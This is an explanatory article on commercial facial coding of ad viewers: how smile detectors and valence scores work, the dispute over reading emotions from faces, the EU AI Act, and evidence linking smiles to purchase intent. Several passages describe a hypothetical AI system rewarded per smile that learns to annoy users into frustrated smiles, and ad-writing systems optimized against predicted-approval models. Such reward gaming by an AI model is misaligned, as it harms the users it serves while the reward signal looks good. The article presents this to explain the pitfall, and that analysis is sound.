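# Commercial facial coding and systems optimized for elicited expressions

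## How software turns a viewer's face into an advertising score

Facial coding means describing facial movements with a fixed scheme. Psychologists first did it by hand, going through film frame by frame. Since about 2010, advertisers have hired firms that do it with software. A webcam films people while they watch an ad, and the software detects from moment to moment whether they smile, frown or raise their eyebrows. The firm combines these readings into a score and compares it with the scores of earlier ads. An expression that an ad, or anything else, draws from a person is called an elicited expression.

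Advertisers want sales, and they care about smiles as a sign of sales to come. A smile score is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the outcome they want. Exam marks are a proxy for learning, and they can rise because pupils have learned more or because they have practised old papers. Similarly, a system tuned to draw smiles may raise smile scores without increasing sales.

Engineers who train AI systems on people's reactions must also decide how to measure those reactions. In this training, the reward is the number that the system learns to increase, and the policy is the rule it learns for choosing what to do. For example, a program that picks cartoons for a child might receive a reward of one point each time a camera registers a smile. It might learn a policy of following any smile with another clip of the same dog. The child's enjoyment affects the training only through the count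 of smiles, so what the program learns depends heavily on how the software counts them.

### From the webcam to the action unit

Affectiva, a company that grew out of the MIT Media Lab, has published its method in more detail than most vendors. *Monitoring Viewer Attention During Online Ads* (Bishay, Page and colleagues, 2025) describes how a test now runs. Market-research agencies recruit viewers online and ask for their consent to be filmed. The viewers watch the ad at home or at work, on their own computer or phone, and answer survey questions about it. The camera records no sound. *Does Facial Coding Generalize Across Cultures?* (el Kaliouby, Kodra and colleagues), which covers Affectiva's work up to January 2014, describes a version in which each person sees the ad twice. The second viewing helps analysts tell an ad that wears out from one that people didn't understand the first time.

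The web made it cheap to collect videos of viewers' faces. In *Crowdsourcing Facial Responses to Online Videos*, McDuff, El Kaliouby and Picard (2012) gathered 3,268 usable face videos for three commercials in under two months. Affectiva's archive now holds millions of sessions from more than 100 countries.

People watching at home or in an office are also often distracted, and the face of a viewer who is texting has little to do with the ad. Affectiva's software looks for four signs of inattention: eyes off the screen, drowsiness, talking and an unattended screen. Talking counts as distraction if it lasts more than a second, while a shorter remark counts as engagement. Closed eyes count as inattention after two seconds, unless the viewer is also smiling or raising the cheeks, because people shut their eyes when they laugh or when a horror trailer frightens them. If the software finds no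 face for over a second, it treats the screen as unattended. When the researchers checked such gaps by hand, 81% were moments of real inattention, and most of the others came from dark or badly cropped pictures. On 520 ordinary test sessions, the whole system scored 0.83 for desktop computers and 0.88 for mobile devices, out of a maximum of 1, on a measure that combines its accuracy on attentive and inattentive moments. Its errors leave some distracted viewers in the sample and remove some attentive ones.

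Next the software has to find the face. *AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022) describes the current generation of the product, in which one neural network locates faces in the picture and another follows four points on each: the outer corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the chin. On about 8,200 test videos, the tracking rate was 94.6%, up from 91.3% for the previous version. It was above 96% for adults between 18 and 54 but only 69.3% for viewers under 18, so a test of an ad for teenagers may lose much of its data at this step.

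The software classifies movements using the Facial Action Coding System, which psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides facial behaviour into numbered action units, each a single visible movement. AU12 is the pull of the lip corners that makes a smile, and AU04 is the drawing together and lowering of the brows. The system is purely descriptive, so a coder who marks AU12 records that the lip corners went up but makes no claim about why.

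Trained human coders marked these units for Affectiva in some 55,000 videos of people watching ads. Affectiva used about 40,900 of the videos to train the software, 5,900 to adjust its settings and 8,200 for the final test. In each frame of a new video, the software straightens and rescales the face, then passes it to two neural networks, which split 20 facial movements between them and score each one. The engineers calibrated the scores so that the software wrongly reports a given movement in 2% of the frames that lack it.

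Researchers usually report the accuracy of such a detector as a ROC AUC. For smiles, this is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen frame with a smile a higher score than a randomly chosen frame without one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AFFDEX 2.0 reaches 0.97 for smiles. Its average over all 20 movements is 0.88, and its lowest value is 0.71, for a dropped jaw. Among viewers aged 65 and over, the average falls to 0.71.

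The output so far is a list of facial movements, but advertisers want to know whether the reaction was good or bad. The industry therefore uses valence, a measure of how positive or negative an expression or feeling is. *From Dials to Facial Coding* (Kodra, Senechal and colleagues, 2013) gives Affectiva's first rule for scoring it. A frame with a smile counts +1. A frame without a smile counts −1 if it shows a brow furrow, a wrinkled nose or lowered lip corners. Any other frame counts 0. Three human coders marked the movements, and the rule converted their marks into scores. A statistical model then learned to estimate the score, anywhere between −1 and +1, directly from the picture of the face.

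| Movement | Action unit | Value in the valence rule | ROC AUC, 2013 system | ROC AUC, AFFDEX 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lip corners pulled up (smile) | AU12 | +1 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Brows drawn together and down | AU04 | −1 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Nose wrinkled | AU09 | −1 | 0.84 (together with a raised upper lip) | 0.89 |
| Lip corners lowered | AU15 | −1 | no separate detector | 0.88 |
| Outer eyebrows raised | AU02 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

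The two systems had different test videos, so the last two columns are a poor guide to progress on any single movement. The valence rule defines a smile as raised lip corners without a brow furrow or a wrinkled nose, so a person who wrinkles the nose while laughing scores −1. A viewer who frowns in concentration also scores −1, and one who watches spellbound with a still face scores 0, the same as one who is bored. The valence model had a ROC AUC of 0.90, but this measures how well it reproduced the rule's labels, which nobody in that test had compared with what the viewers felt.

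AFFDEX 2.0 still computes valence by weighing positive facial movements against negative ones, and now counts a raised cheek as positive. It scores emotions in a similar way. Anger, for example, is a weighted sum of a brow furrow, lowered lip corners and pressed lips, reduced by a smile or raised brows. The weights come from a companion scheme by Friesen and Ekman that links combinations of action units to emotions. The company had no such scheme for sentimentality, so it compared faces during 15 sentimental ads with faces during 15 others and kept the 12 combinations of movements that distinguished the two groups. The resulting measure separated the two kinds of ad fairly well, with a ROC AUC of 0.79, but was much weaker at identifying the sentimental moments within an ad, at 0.60. The paper mentions no separate set of ads for checking either figure.

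### From single frames to a score for the ad

People watching ads usually show no expression that the software can code. In *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent* (2014), McDuff, el Kaliouby, Cohn and Picard used facial responses to 170 ads to predict how much viewers liked them and whether they said they would buy. Of 3.7 million frames, 82.8% contained no coded expression, and nearly half of the recordings of viewers contained none at all.

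When an expression is rare, even a detector with a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. If one frame in a hundred shows a real wrinkled nose, a detector that fires wrongly on 2% of the other frames will produce about two false alarms for each real case, even if it misses none. This is one reason the firms report on panels and seldom on individuals. They align the recordings to the ad's timeline and average the scores at each moment. Random false alarms spread across the whole ad and raise the curve slightly everywhere, while smiles at a joke occur together and form a peak. Averaging does not remove errors that the ad itself causes, such as when many viewers speak at the same point and the software mistakes their moving lips for smiles.

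The software then reduces the resulting curve to a few numbers, commonly its mean, its highest point and its slope from beginning to end. An ad that amuses people throughout and an ad with one big laugh at the end can have the same mean but very different peaks and slopes, so the choice of summary favours one kind of ad over another.

In *Applications of Automated Facial Coding in Media Measurement* (2016), McDuff and El Kaliouby, who had by then collected over two million responses, say that facial coding data remain hard to interpret without something to compare them with. Norms, the distribution of scores from earlier ads, provide that comparison. If an ad's peak valence is 0.3 and four fifths of comparable ads peaked lower, the ad is at the 80th percentile.

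Deciding which ads are comparable is harder. Affectiva builds norms by region, because people in some countries show less on their faces. It gives a national market its own norms once it has tested at least 50 ads there, and uses worldwide norms until then. Expressions also vary by product category. In a joint study of more than 200 ads with the food company Mars, chocolate ads drew more positive expressions than rice ads, which tend to be practical in tone. A good rice ad could therefore score poorly against a norm that covers all products.

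The test location affects the results. Around 2013 Affectiva ran about 60% of its facial coding studies in central locations, mainly because internet connections in emerging countries were too limited for online tests. At these sites the company used an offline version of its software, and a moderator might be present. When it tested 12 ads in Japan both at central locations and online at home, the curves had broadly the same shape, but people at home showed more variation and more negative expressions. The software also affects the results. After Affectiva trained a new detector on faint smiles and ran its existing Asian recordings through it, the number of detected smiles doubled, so a norm from the old detector would have been useless for judging an ad with the new one.

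Comparing an ad's score with norms shows how it ranks, but not whether a high score is good. Kodra and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared facial measurements with an older method, in which viewers turn a dial to show how interested they are. They used correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when two measures tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. For a sitcom, the smiles of ten people had a correlation of 0.66 with the dial readings of 216 others. For a crime drama, valence had a correlation of −0.37 with the dial, so interest tended to be higher when faces looked more negative. Ten or eleven faces are a small sample, but it makes sense that viewers would frown at a murder in a drama that interests them. Editing the drama to raise its valence could therefore have made it less interesting to them.

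Someone has to decide beforehand which expressions an ad should elicit, because the software doesn't. When the conservation group WildAid tested a Chinese campaign against ivory, viewers' expressions were most negative during shots of elephant carcasses. The researchers counted this as a success because the ad was meant to shock.

### Who sells the scores and what they decide

In January 2012, Millward Brown, a research company now part of Kantar, added Affectiva's method to Link, its standard test of ads before release. Unilever adopted the method for all its Link tests from January 2013 and used it on 1,855 ads in 60 countries that year. About 40% of Unilever's tests used animatics, rough animated storyboards that an agency can still change cheaply.

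In one such case, a valence curve led to changes in an Indonesian ad for Clear, an anti-dandruff shampoo. The ad was meant to sell a menthol version to people whose scalps itch under motorcycle helmets. Valence was high in the first half but dropped sharply after the characters entered a garage, and viewers did not respond well to the final scene, which showed the product's benefit. The analysts concluded that the ad had shown the itching too briefly for the solution to make sense. The agency changed the story to show the problem earlier and more often. El Kaliouby and colleagues call the new version more persuasive but give no sales figures for either one.

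The service still exists under a different owner. The Swedish company Smart Eye, which makes systems that monitor drivers, bought Affectiva in 2021 for $73.5 million, according to Korosec's *Emotion-detection software startup Affectiva acquired for $73.5M*. In January 2025 iMotions, another Smart Eye subsidiary, announced that it would take over Affectiva's ad-testing business. On its product page, *Facial Coding for Ad Testing*, iMotions says it has norms from more than 100,000 ads and 18 million faces in around 90 countries, and that over a quarter of the world's 500 largest companies use the service. It says clients can use the results to fix a confusing story, cut a long ad down to its most engaging moments, or check whether viewers are engaged when the brand appears. They can also move their budget to the ads that hold up best on a second viewing. The company's 2026 product news includes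 a version of the emotion software for Android devices.

Kantar remains a major customer. Affectiva announced in October 2024 that the two companies had renewed their partnership for three years. New Digital Age reports that for Kantar's 2025 study of Christmas advertising, the company asked 4,050 British consumers about 27 ads and also used Affectiva's facial coding. Kantar sells facial coding as an optional module in its current test, LINK+. NielsenIQ, a large market-research company, has by contrast withdrawn from facial coding. Realeyes, for years Affectiva's main rival, spun off its advertising business as Adverteyes in November 2025. Daily Research News Online reports that it did so to concentrate on its identity product, Verifeye.

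Ad tests no longer need viewers, which is the larger change of the last few years. Kantar says that LINK AI, another of its products, predicts an ad's success in under 15 minutes "without a consumer sample". The software analyses the ad and estimates how people would have responded, based on more than 300,000 earlier ad tests. PreView, the main product of Adverteyes, works similarly. Its models were trained on records of attention, emotion and sales, and the company says PreView can predict which ads will sell best.

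These products resemble what AI researchers call a reward model, which learns to predict people's approval and then supplies the reward for training another model. A developer might collect 10,000 human ratings of short stories, train one model to predict the ratings, and have it grade millions of stories as a second model writes them. LINK AI would fill the same role if someone trained an ad-writing system to raise LINK AI's predictions. A panel of viewers is slow and expensive, which limits how often anyone can consult it while making an ad. Kantar's software can score thousands of ads within hours. Adverteyes designed PreView for advertising run by AI agents, according to MarTech Series' *Realeyes Spins Out Adverteyes, a Creative Intelligence Company*.

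## What a smile does and does not show about a person's feelings

Even software that detected every smile correctly would only count smiles. An advertiser who buys the count, or an engineer who uses it as a reward for an AI system, assumes that people who smile are pleased. Psychologists have argued for decades about how far anyone can infer feelings from faces.

### The dispute over emotions and expressions

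Paul Ekman, who helped create the Facial Action Coding System, is the best-known advocate of the basic-emotion view. According to this view, people everywhere share a small set of emotions, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise, and each has a typical facial expression that evolved as a signal to others. The expression of happiness combines AU12, which pulls up the lip corners, with AU06, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the outer corners of the eyes. Psychologists call this combination a Duchenne smile, and many have treated it as the mark of real enjoyment.

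Ekman's followers believe that emotions have an underlying link to facial expressions, but they don't claim that every happy person smiles. They say that people also learn display rules, which are social habits about what to show and when, so a mourner may hide amusement and an employee may hide anger. They treat such cases as interference with the link.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence linking facial expressions to emotions and found it too weak to justify reading a person's emotional state from the face. The review examined how reliably each emotion produces the expression associated with it, whether that expression is specific to the emotion, and whether the results hold across cultures and situations.

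Barrett and colleagues cite an analysis of how reliably people make the face predicted for an emotion, which combined 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people feeling one of the six emotions made the predicted face 22% of the time, with a range of 11% to 35% for individual emotions. Barrett and colleagues count anything under 20% as no support for the basic-emotion view and require 70% to call the evidence strong. People smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they don't.

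There is less evidence on specificity, because few studies report how often people make an expression without feeling the associated emotion. Interpreting a smile requires that rate. Suppose half the audience is pleased by an ad, and 30% of the pleased viewers smile, along with 10% of the others. Three out of four smiles then come from pleased viewers. If 30% of the others also smiled, a smile would give no information about whether a viewer was pleased.

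Much of the evidence for universal expressions comes from experiments in which people look at photographs of posed faces and choose an emotion from a short list. This method inflates agreement because people who can pick only from happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust can't answer that a scowling man looks puzzled, though people do choose that answer when researchers offer it. When the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, heard a short story and chose between two faces, they picked the expected face more often than chance only if one face looked pleasant and the other unpleasant. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as a threat.

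These findings cast less doubt on reading valence from faces than on reading specific emotions such as anger or fear, since observers in very different societies can tell a pleasant face from an unpleasant one. That could partly reassure ad testers. However, the experiments measured how observers read faces, and most of the people photographed were posing, so the observers' agreement doesn't show that those people felt the way they looked.

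Nobody can measure an emotion directly to check whether a smile matches it. Barrett and colleagues found no pattern of heart rate, sweating or brain activity that reliably identifies one emotion across studies. Researchers therefore mostly ask people how they feel and compare the answer with the face. People may misremember their feelings or lack the words for them, so some of the mismatch between faces and answers could come from inaccurate answers.

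*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) is a more detailed meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. When Durán and Fernández-Dols counted only complete expressions coded with the Facial Action Coding System, emotion and expression occurred together at an average rate of 0.13. The rate rose to 0.23 when they included partial expressions and other coding methods. The average correlation between the strength of a feeling and the strength of its expression was 0.30, which means that 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in one goes with variation in the other. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

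A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses in the field. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols's main analysis of happiness excluded studies of amusement and studies that followed the same person from moment to moment. According to the reply, the link would probably look stronger with these included. The objection matters for advertising, because many ads try to amuse people and facial coding follows viewers from moment to moment.

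The two sides disagree mainly about the standard for judging the correlation. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a general theory of human behaviour, but poor for deciding whether a particular person enjoyed a particular joke.

Ad testers rarely need to decide what one person's smile means, because they average over a panel. Psychologists Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and others argue that facial expressions carry graded information, with many shades between the six textbook faces, and that their meaning is clearer when one knows what the person is reacting to. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports a large experiment in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 videos chosen to stir emotions. The participants reported at least 21 distinct kinds of feeling. The researchers could use the expressions a video drew to predict, with high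 accuracy, the average feeling it produced. Individuals varied a great deal, partly because they felt different things, and many expressions were subtler in Japan.

The invented audience from above shows why averages are much more reliable than single smiles. If 200 pleased people watch an ad, about 60 will smile, compared with about 20 of 200 indifferent people. These totals typically vary by only six or seven smiles by chance, so the two audiences are easy to tell apart. But when one person smiles, there is still a one in four chance that the person is not pleased. An AI assistant that reacts to one user's face at one moment has only this weaker evidence.

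Averages have limits too. The experiment compared videos that evoked very different feelings, but advertisers often want to choose between two cuts of the same ad. A larger panel also doesn't help if something in the ad makes people smile for a reason other than pleasure.

*A practical evaluation of biometric measures for understanding the consumer experience* (Wagner and Hort, 2025) reviews recent studies in which people tasted food and drink. The tasters showed little expression when they liked a product, and negative expressions were often more informative. Questionnaires still often distinguished the products better than facial expressions did. Chewing interferes with smiling, so the comparison with ads is imperfect. Wagner and Hort think facial coding may be more useful outside the laboratory, and they value it for following a reaction over time, which a questionnaire at the end can't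 do.

### Smiles of frustration

A clear case of smiling without pleasure comes from the same laboratory as Affectiva's technology. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) set out to compare the faces of people who acted an emotion with those of people who felt it. Picard co-founded Affectiva.

For the acted version, 15 employees of a large company spoke to a cartoon figure on a screen. The figure asked them to describe one of their most frustrating experiences, then one of their most delightful, and encouraged them to show the feeling in their face and voice. Close to 90% did not smile while acting frustration.

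For the natural version, the researchers told 27 graduate students at MIT that they would be judging the usability of a web form, which was in fact rigged. The form displayed a made-up claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes, and a large timer ran in the middle of the screen. After the students submitted the form, they got an error message saying that the date was in the wrong format, although the form had never specified one. The next error was that their "About Me" text had fewer than 500 characters, and they had to type everything again because they could not copy and paste. They then had to decipher distorted letters that were almost impossible to read, and the program rejected every answer. Finally, they were asked to look into the camera and explain why, unlike most people, they had failed to finish in time.

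Three students guessed the trick, and the researchers dropped their recordings. Nearly 90% of the rest smiled while giving this feedback, though they later rated themselves as frustrated. Two students said they had been too annoyed to share a happy memory in the next part of the experiment.

Hoque and colleagues then trained five standard programs to sort the recordings into frustration, delight and neutral, using both face and voice. The programs were right on average 82% of the time for the acted recordings but only 42% for the natural ones. A vendor that tests its software on actors could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will work on customers.

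The researchers suspected that the two kinds of smile differ in timing. They took 34 clips of people smiling, 20 from the form and 14 recorded afterwards, as the students watched a video of a baby laughing uncontrollably. Software rated the strength of the smile in every frame from 0 to 100. The researchers cut each clip into one-second pieces and described each piece with four numbers: its average strength, the share of its frames above the average for the whole clip, how fast the smile was growing or fading, and how its peak compared with the highest peak in the clip. A program then learned to separate the two groups. Ten people who knew nothing about the experiment watched the same clips without sound and guessed which group each belonged to.

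| | Smiles at the baby video | Smiles at the rigged form |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clips | 14 | 20 |
| Average length | 13.8 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Average strength (0 to 100) | 76 | 47 |
| Accuracy of the ten people | 84% | 54% |
| Accuracy of the best program | 91% | 100% |

In several students, delight built up gradually to a peak, while frustration sometimes began with a broad social smile that soon vanished. The best program received one-second pieces of each smile in order and classified 92% of the smiles correctly. A similar program that received only the averages of those pieces reached 85%, so the order of events helped to tell the smiles apart. Human judges classified 69% correctly and mistook some of the frustrated smiles for delighted ones.

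Thirty-four clips is a small sample, and Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that their testing method can give optimistic results. All the frustrated smiles also came from people filling in a form and all the delighted ones from people watching a video, so the program may partly have learned to tell typing from watching. This gives little reason to expect 92% accuracy in a living room. The evidence that frustrated people smile is stronger, and it is not confined to MIT students. Hoque and colleagues cite an earlier study in which preschool children showed more Duchenne smiles after failing at a task than after succeeding.

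A system rewarded with one point per smile would score nearly as well with the rigged form as with the laughing baby. Affectiva's original valence rule would not help, because it does not account for what caused a smile. If engineers instead multiplied each smile's length by its strength, the averages in the table would give a delighted smile about three times the reward of a frustrated one. This is an improvement, but a program would still get about as much reward for annoying a user into three brief smiles as for delighting her once. Annoying people may also be easier, since a form can fail repeatedly while a joke gets less funny each time. The program could learn to annoy people without intending to, simply by trying different actions and repeating the ones that were rewarded.

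### Smiling for company and for the camera

People also smile to communicate. For *Social and Emotional Messages of Smiling* (1979), Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston observed people in bowling alleys, at hockey games and on the street. Bowlers often smiled when they looked at or talked to their companions, but not necessarily after a good roll. Hockey fans smiled both when they were socially engaged and when things went well for their team. Pedestrians smiled far more when they were talking to someone, but good weather made only a slight difference. Success and pleasure play some part in smiling, but being with other people often matters more.

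More recent observations of judo fighters support the same conclusion. In one study that Barrett and colleagues describe, only 8 of 55 winners showed a Duchenne smile after the match, and all 8 were interacting with someone at the time. In both that study and a second one, interacting with the audience predicted a winner's smile better than the winner's reported happiness did.

Social influences on smiling may persist even when a viewer watches an ad alone at home. In 1991, the psychologist Alan Fridlund showed people a pleasant video under four conditions and measured their smiling with electrodes on the face. Some watched with a friend, and the rest watched alone. Of those alone, some believed that a friend was watching the same video in another room, some believed that a friend nearby was busy with something else, and some had no friend involved. People smiled more in more social situations,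 and those who merely believed that a friend was watching elsewhere smiled about as much as those with a friend beside them. Their reported feelings did not follow the same pattern. Fridlund concluded that people can smile for an audience they only imagine.

In an ad test, the camera itself may make viewers feel watched. Hoque and colleagues noticed in a trial run that many participants felt awkward when they first looked into the camera and laughed out of embarrassment, whatever the researchers were trying to make them feel. They added a warm-up question and used only the recording that followed. An ad test without a warm-up could record embarrassment as enjoyment of the opening scene. Comparison with norms will cancel out the camera's effect if it is the same for every ad, but not if one ad makes people think of friends and another doesn't. A beer commercial set at a party might draw more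 social smiles than one about brewing, even if viewers enjoy both equally.

People can also smile on purpose. Checking for a Duchenne smile does little to rule this out, because experiments have shown that people can produce one deliberately when they aren't happy. Children learn to fake smiles early. In experiments by the psychologist Pamela Cole, preschoolers unwrapped a disappointing present, such as a pair of broken sunglasses. They smiled and thanked the adult who had given it to them, although they often looked down and slumped their shoulders. A system that tracked only their mouths and cheeks would have recorded a positive reaction to the gift.

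People who are paid the same fee for an ad test regardless of their expressions have little reason to pose. Trainers who know that an agent is learning from their faces have more reason to, because their expressions have consequences. A user who discovers that her assistant tries harder when she frowns may start frowning at good answers too. For most of the six emotions, posed faces also match the textbook expressions more closely than spontaneous ones do. Software designed to detect those expressions could therefore respond more strongly to acted emotions than to felt ones.

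### How firms and regulators have responded

Microsoft once sold the Emotion API, a service that other companies could build into their products to detect emotions from faces. Barrett and colleagues quote its website as describing these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the functions of its Azure Face service that were meant to infer emotional states, and those that estimated attributes such as age, gender and whether a person was smiling. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. The company said that experts did not agree on a definition of emotion, that inferences might not generalize across uses, regions and groups of people, and that the practice raised privacy concerns. It kept the technology for some controlled purposes,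 such as an app that describes their surroundings to blind people.

Other firms still measure expressions but claim less about what they show. Hume AI sells software that scores faces on 48 dimensions with emotional names. The company says on its page *About the Science* that the labels reflect how people tend to describe an expression and "should not be treated as direct inferences of emotional experience". That description is defensible, but a customer who uses the score for "joy" to choose between two ads is still likely to infer that viewers felt joy.

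The European Union's AI Act of 2024 reflects the scientific doubts. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the face or voice). The Act bans these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere they are legal but classed as high-risk, and must meet requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight. Anyone who uses one must also inform the people exposed to it.

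The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, give the reasons. They state that expressions of emotion vary considerably between cultures and situations, and even within one person. They also list the technology's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues had already described the evidence on facial expressions in almost exactly these words. The recitals add that the systems can lead to discrimination and intrude on people's rights, and that workers and pupils are in a weak position to refuse.

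Only some of the rules apply so far. The ban took effect in February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed those for this category to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The duty to inform people was not delayed and has applied since 2 August 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mostly postponed deadlines and changed little of the law's substance. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

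An ordinary ad test, in which volunteers watch at home and agree to be filmed, falls outside the ban. If the firm reports joy or sentimentality, it is inferring emotions and will have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. A firm that reports only smiles may be exempt from those duties, because the recitals exclude the detection of obvious expressions such as a smile or a frown, unless someone uses them to infer an emotion. This exclusion is harder to apply to an AI agent that earns a reward for every smile, because its software might contain no emotion labels even though its developers might have chosen smiles as signs of pleasure.

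## From smiles to liking, sharing and the intention to buy

Advertisers can partly avoid the dispute over what a smile means, because they don't need to know what a viewer felt as long as the ads that draw smiles also make people want the product. Researchers check this by asking the people they film whether they liked the ad, whether they would share it and how likely they are to buy the brand. The last answer is called purchase intent, and people who say they will buy a product may never do so.

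Most of this research assumes a chain of effects that marketing scholars call the affect-transfer hypothesis. An ad produces a feeling, and people who enjoy the feeling like the ad. Some of that liking passes to the brand, and people who like a brand better become more willing to buy it. Smiles come at the start of this chain and purchase intent at the end, so if any step between them is weak, smiles would be a poor guide to intent.

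### Predicting which ads people like

McDuff and colleagues collected the responses to 170 ads described earlier to find out whether facial responses could replace survey answers. The 1,223 viewers watched about ten ads each, producing over 12,000 recordings. They reported how much they liked each ad, and stated their purchase intent before and after watching it. The change in intent is a better measure of the ad's effect than the final answer alone, because someone who eats the same chocolate bar every day will report a high intent to buy it whatever the ad is like.

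The researchers then trained a model to tell successful ads from unsuccessful ones using only the facial responses. The model's ROC AUC was 0.84 for liking and about 0.75 for purchase intent. Given 100 pairs of ads, each with one well-liked and one poorly liked ad, the model would therefore identify the well-liked ad about 84 times.

The figure for purchase intent fell to 0.68 when the model was tested on people who were not in its training data. Each viewer watched several ads, so the same person could otherwise appear in both the training data and the test data. If a few viewers smile at everything and also give generous answers, for example, a model can score well by recognising them, without learning much about ads. A company testing a new ad nearly always recruits new viewers, so 0.68 is the more realistic figure. It is better than guessing, but the model would still get about one pair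 in three wrong.

How much people liked an ad was also almost unrelated to how much it changed their purchase intent. The correlation was 0.069, so one accounts for about half a percent of the variation in the other. On these data, choosing the best-liked of several ads would raise intent hardly more than choosing one at random.

The model could predict both liking and purchase intent from faces, even though the two had little to do with each other, because it could use different features of the response for each. Well-liked ads drew more expressions, especially positive ones. For purchase intent, the timing of smiles also mattered, and the successful ads tended to show the brand just before the biggest smile.

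### When more smiling stops helping

A smaller study, *Why, When and How Much to Entertain Consumers in Advertisements?* (Teixeira, Picard and el Kaliouby, 2013), looked more closely at how smiling might raise purchase intent and where it might stop doing so. The researchers took a random sample of 82 television ads for 35 brands of soft drinks, alcohol and confectionery. They recruited 275 people to watch some of the ads at home or at work, and 178 remained in the final data. Viewers could skip an ad, as they can online. Affectiva's software measured their smiles throughout, and the researchers used these as their measure of how much each ad entertained each person.

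Teixeira and colleagues expected entertainment to work in two ways. Indirectly, an entertaining ad keeps people watching to the end, and those who see the whole ad are more likely to want the product. Entertainment also directly changes how persuasive the ad is for someone who is watching it. The indirect effect should always help, since people don't skip an ad for being too entertaining. The direct effect could do harm if the entertainment leaves too little time or attention for the product.

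Their statistical model has one equation for each outcome. The first estimates how smiling affects the chance that a person watches to the end. The second estimates purchase intent from smiling, the square of smiling and whether the person kept watching. The researchers fitted the two equations together because taking viewing as fixed would have hidden any effect entertainment has on purchase intent by keeping people watching. They also accounted for differences between people and between ads, and for whether viewers had already considered the brand, had seen the ad before or cared about that kind of product.

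More smiling went with more completed viewing all the way up the scale. The direct effect on purchase intent rose and then fell. With E for the amount of smiling, from 0 to 1, the estimate is

direct effect = 0.905E − 1.014E²

The first term raises intent in proportion to smiling. The second lowers it, only slightly when E is small, but it grows faster than the first. Intent peaks at E = 0.45, where the slope, 0.905 − 2.028E, is zero. Beyond E = 0.89 the net effect is negative, meaning that a viewer would be less inclined to buy than if the ad had drawn no smiles.

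The indirect route raises the best level of smiling to about 0.55, assuming the extra viewing contributes roughly 0.21E, as in the last column of the table. The numbers have no everyday unit and are useful only for comparing one level with another.

| Amount of smiling (E) | Direct effect on purchase intent | Direct and indirect effects together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
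| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 1 | −0.11 | 0.10 |

An advertiser and a video website could therefore want different ads. The website earns more when people keep watching, so it does best with the most entertaining ads. For the advertiser, an ad at 0.75 is worse than one at 0.55, even though more people finish it. Teixeira and colleagues similarly conclude that companies should entertain more when they want attention for a brand and less when they want to turn interest into purchases. They estimate that as many as a quarter of television ads are past the best level of entertainment.

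The falling side of the curve is less certain than the rising side, because few ads in the sample drew very high levels of smiling. The fitted equation is also a parabola, which is symmetrical, so it could turn downwards where there were few ads even if purchase intent really rose and then levelled off. The study gives decent evidence that the benefit of extra smiles shrinks, but weaker evidence that very funny ads put people off buying. The exact value of 0.55 is not very reliable.

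Teixeira and colleagues also used the ads unedited. They considered adding and deleting scenes to make ads more or less entertaining, which would have given better evidence of cause and effect. They decided against it because edited ads would no longer be real ones, and because the edits might change more than the entertainment. The funniest ads in the sample may therefore differ from the others in ways that nobody measured. For instance, brands with nothing new to say about their product may rely more on jokes, and their ads would then persuade fewer people for reasons unrelated to the laughter.

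### Whether the brand comes before the smile

Teixeira and colleagues next divided each person's smiles into those before the brand first appeared and those after it. Smiles after the brand's appearance went with higher purchase intent. Smiles before it did not, and may even have reduced intent slightly. (The abstract of the 2013 manuscript has this the wrong way round. The abstract of the published version, *Why, When, and How Much to Entertain Consumers in Advertisements?*, corrects it.)

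Suppose a yoghurt ad shows a dog stealing a pot and getting its nose stuck. In one version, viewers can read the label before the dog arrives. In the other, the pot is blank and the brand appears only in the last two seconds, after viewers have stopped laughing. Both versions could draw the same smiles and earn the same facial coding score, but the results suggest that the first would sell the brand better. McDuff and colleagues likewise found that successful ads showed the brand just before the peak smile. However, the two studies share two authors and a company's technology, so they support each other less than unconnected studies would.

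The first of two main explanations is that entertainment crowds out information about the product. An ad's time and its viewers' attention are limited, so a long joke can leave viewers with little idea of what the product is or why they might want it. Marketing researchers made this argument about humour as early as 1973. It explains well why purchase intent might fall when an ad is too entertaining. But lost time alone can't explain why the order matters, because the stuck dog takes up the same amount of time in both versions of the yoghurt ad.

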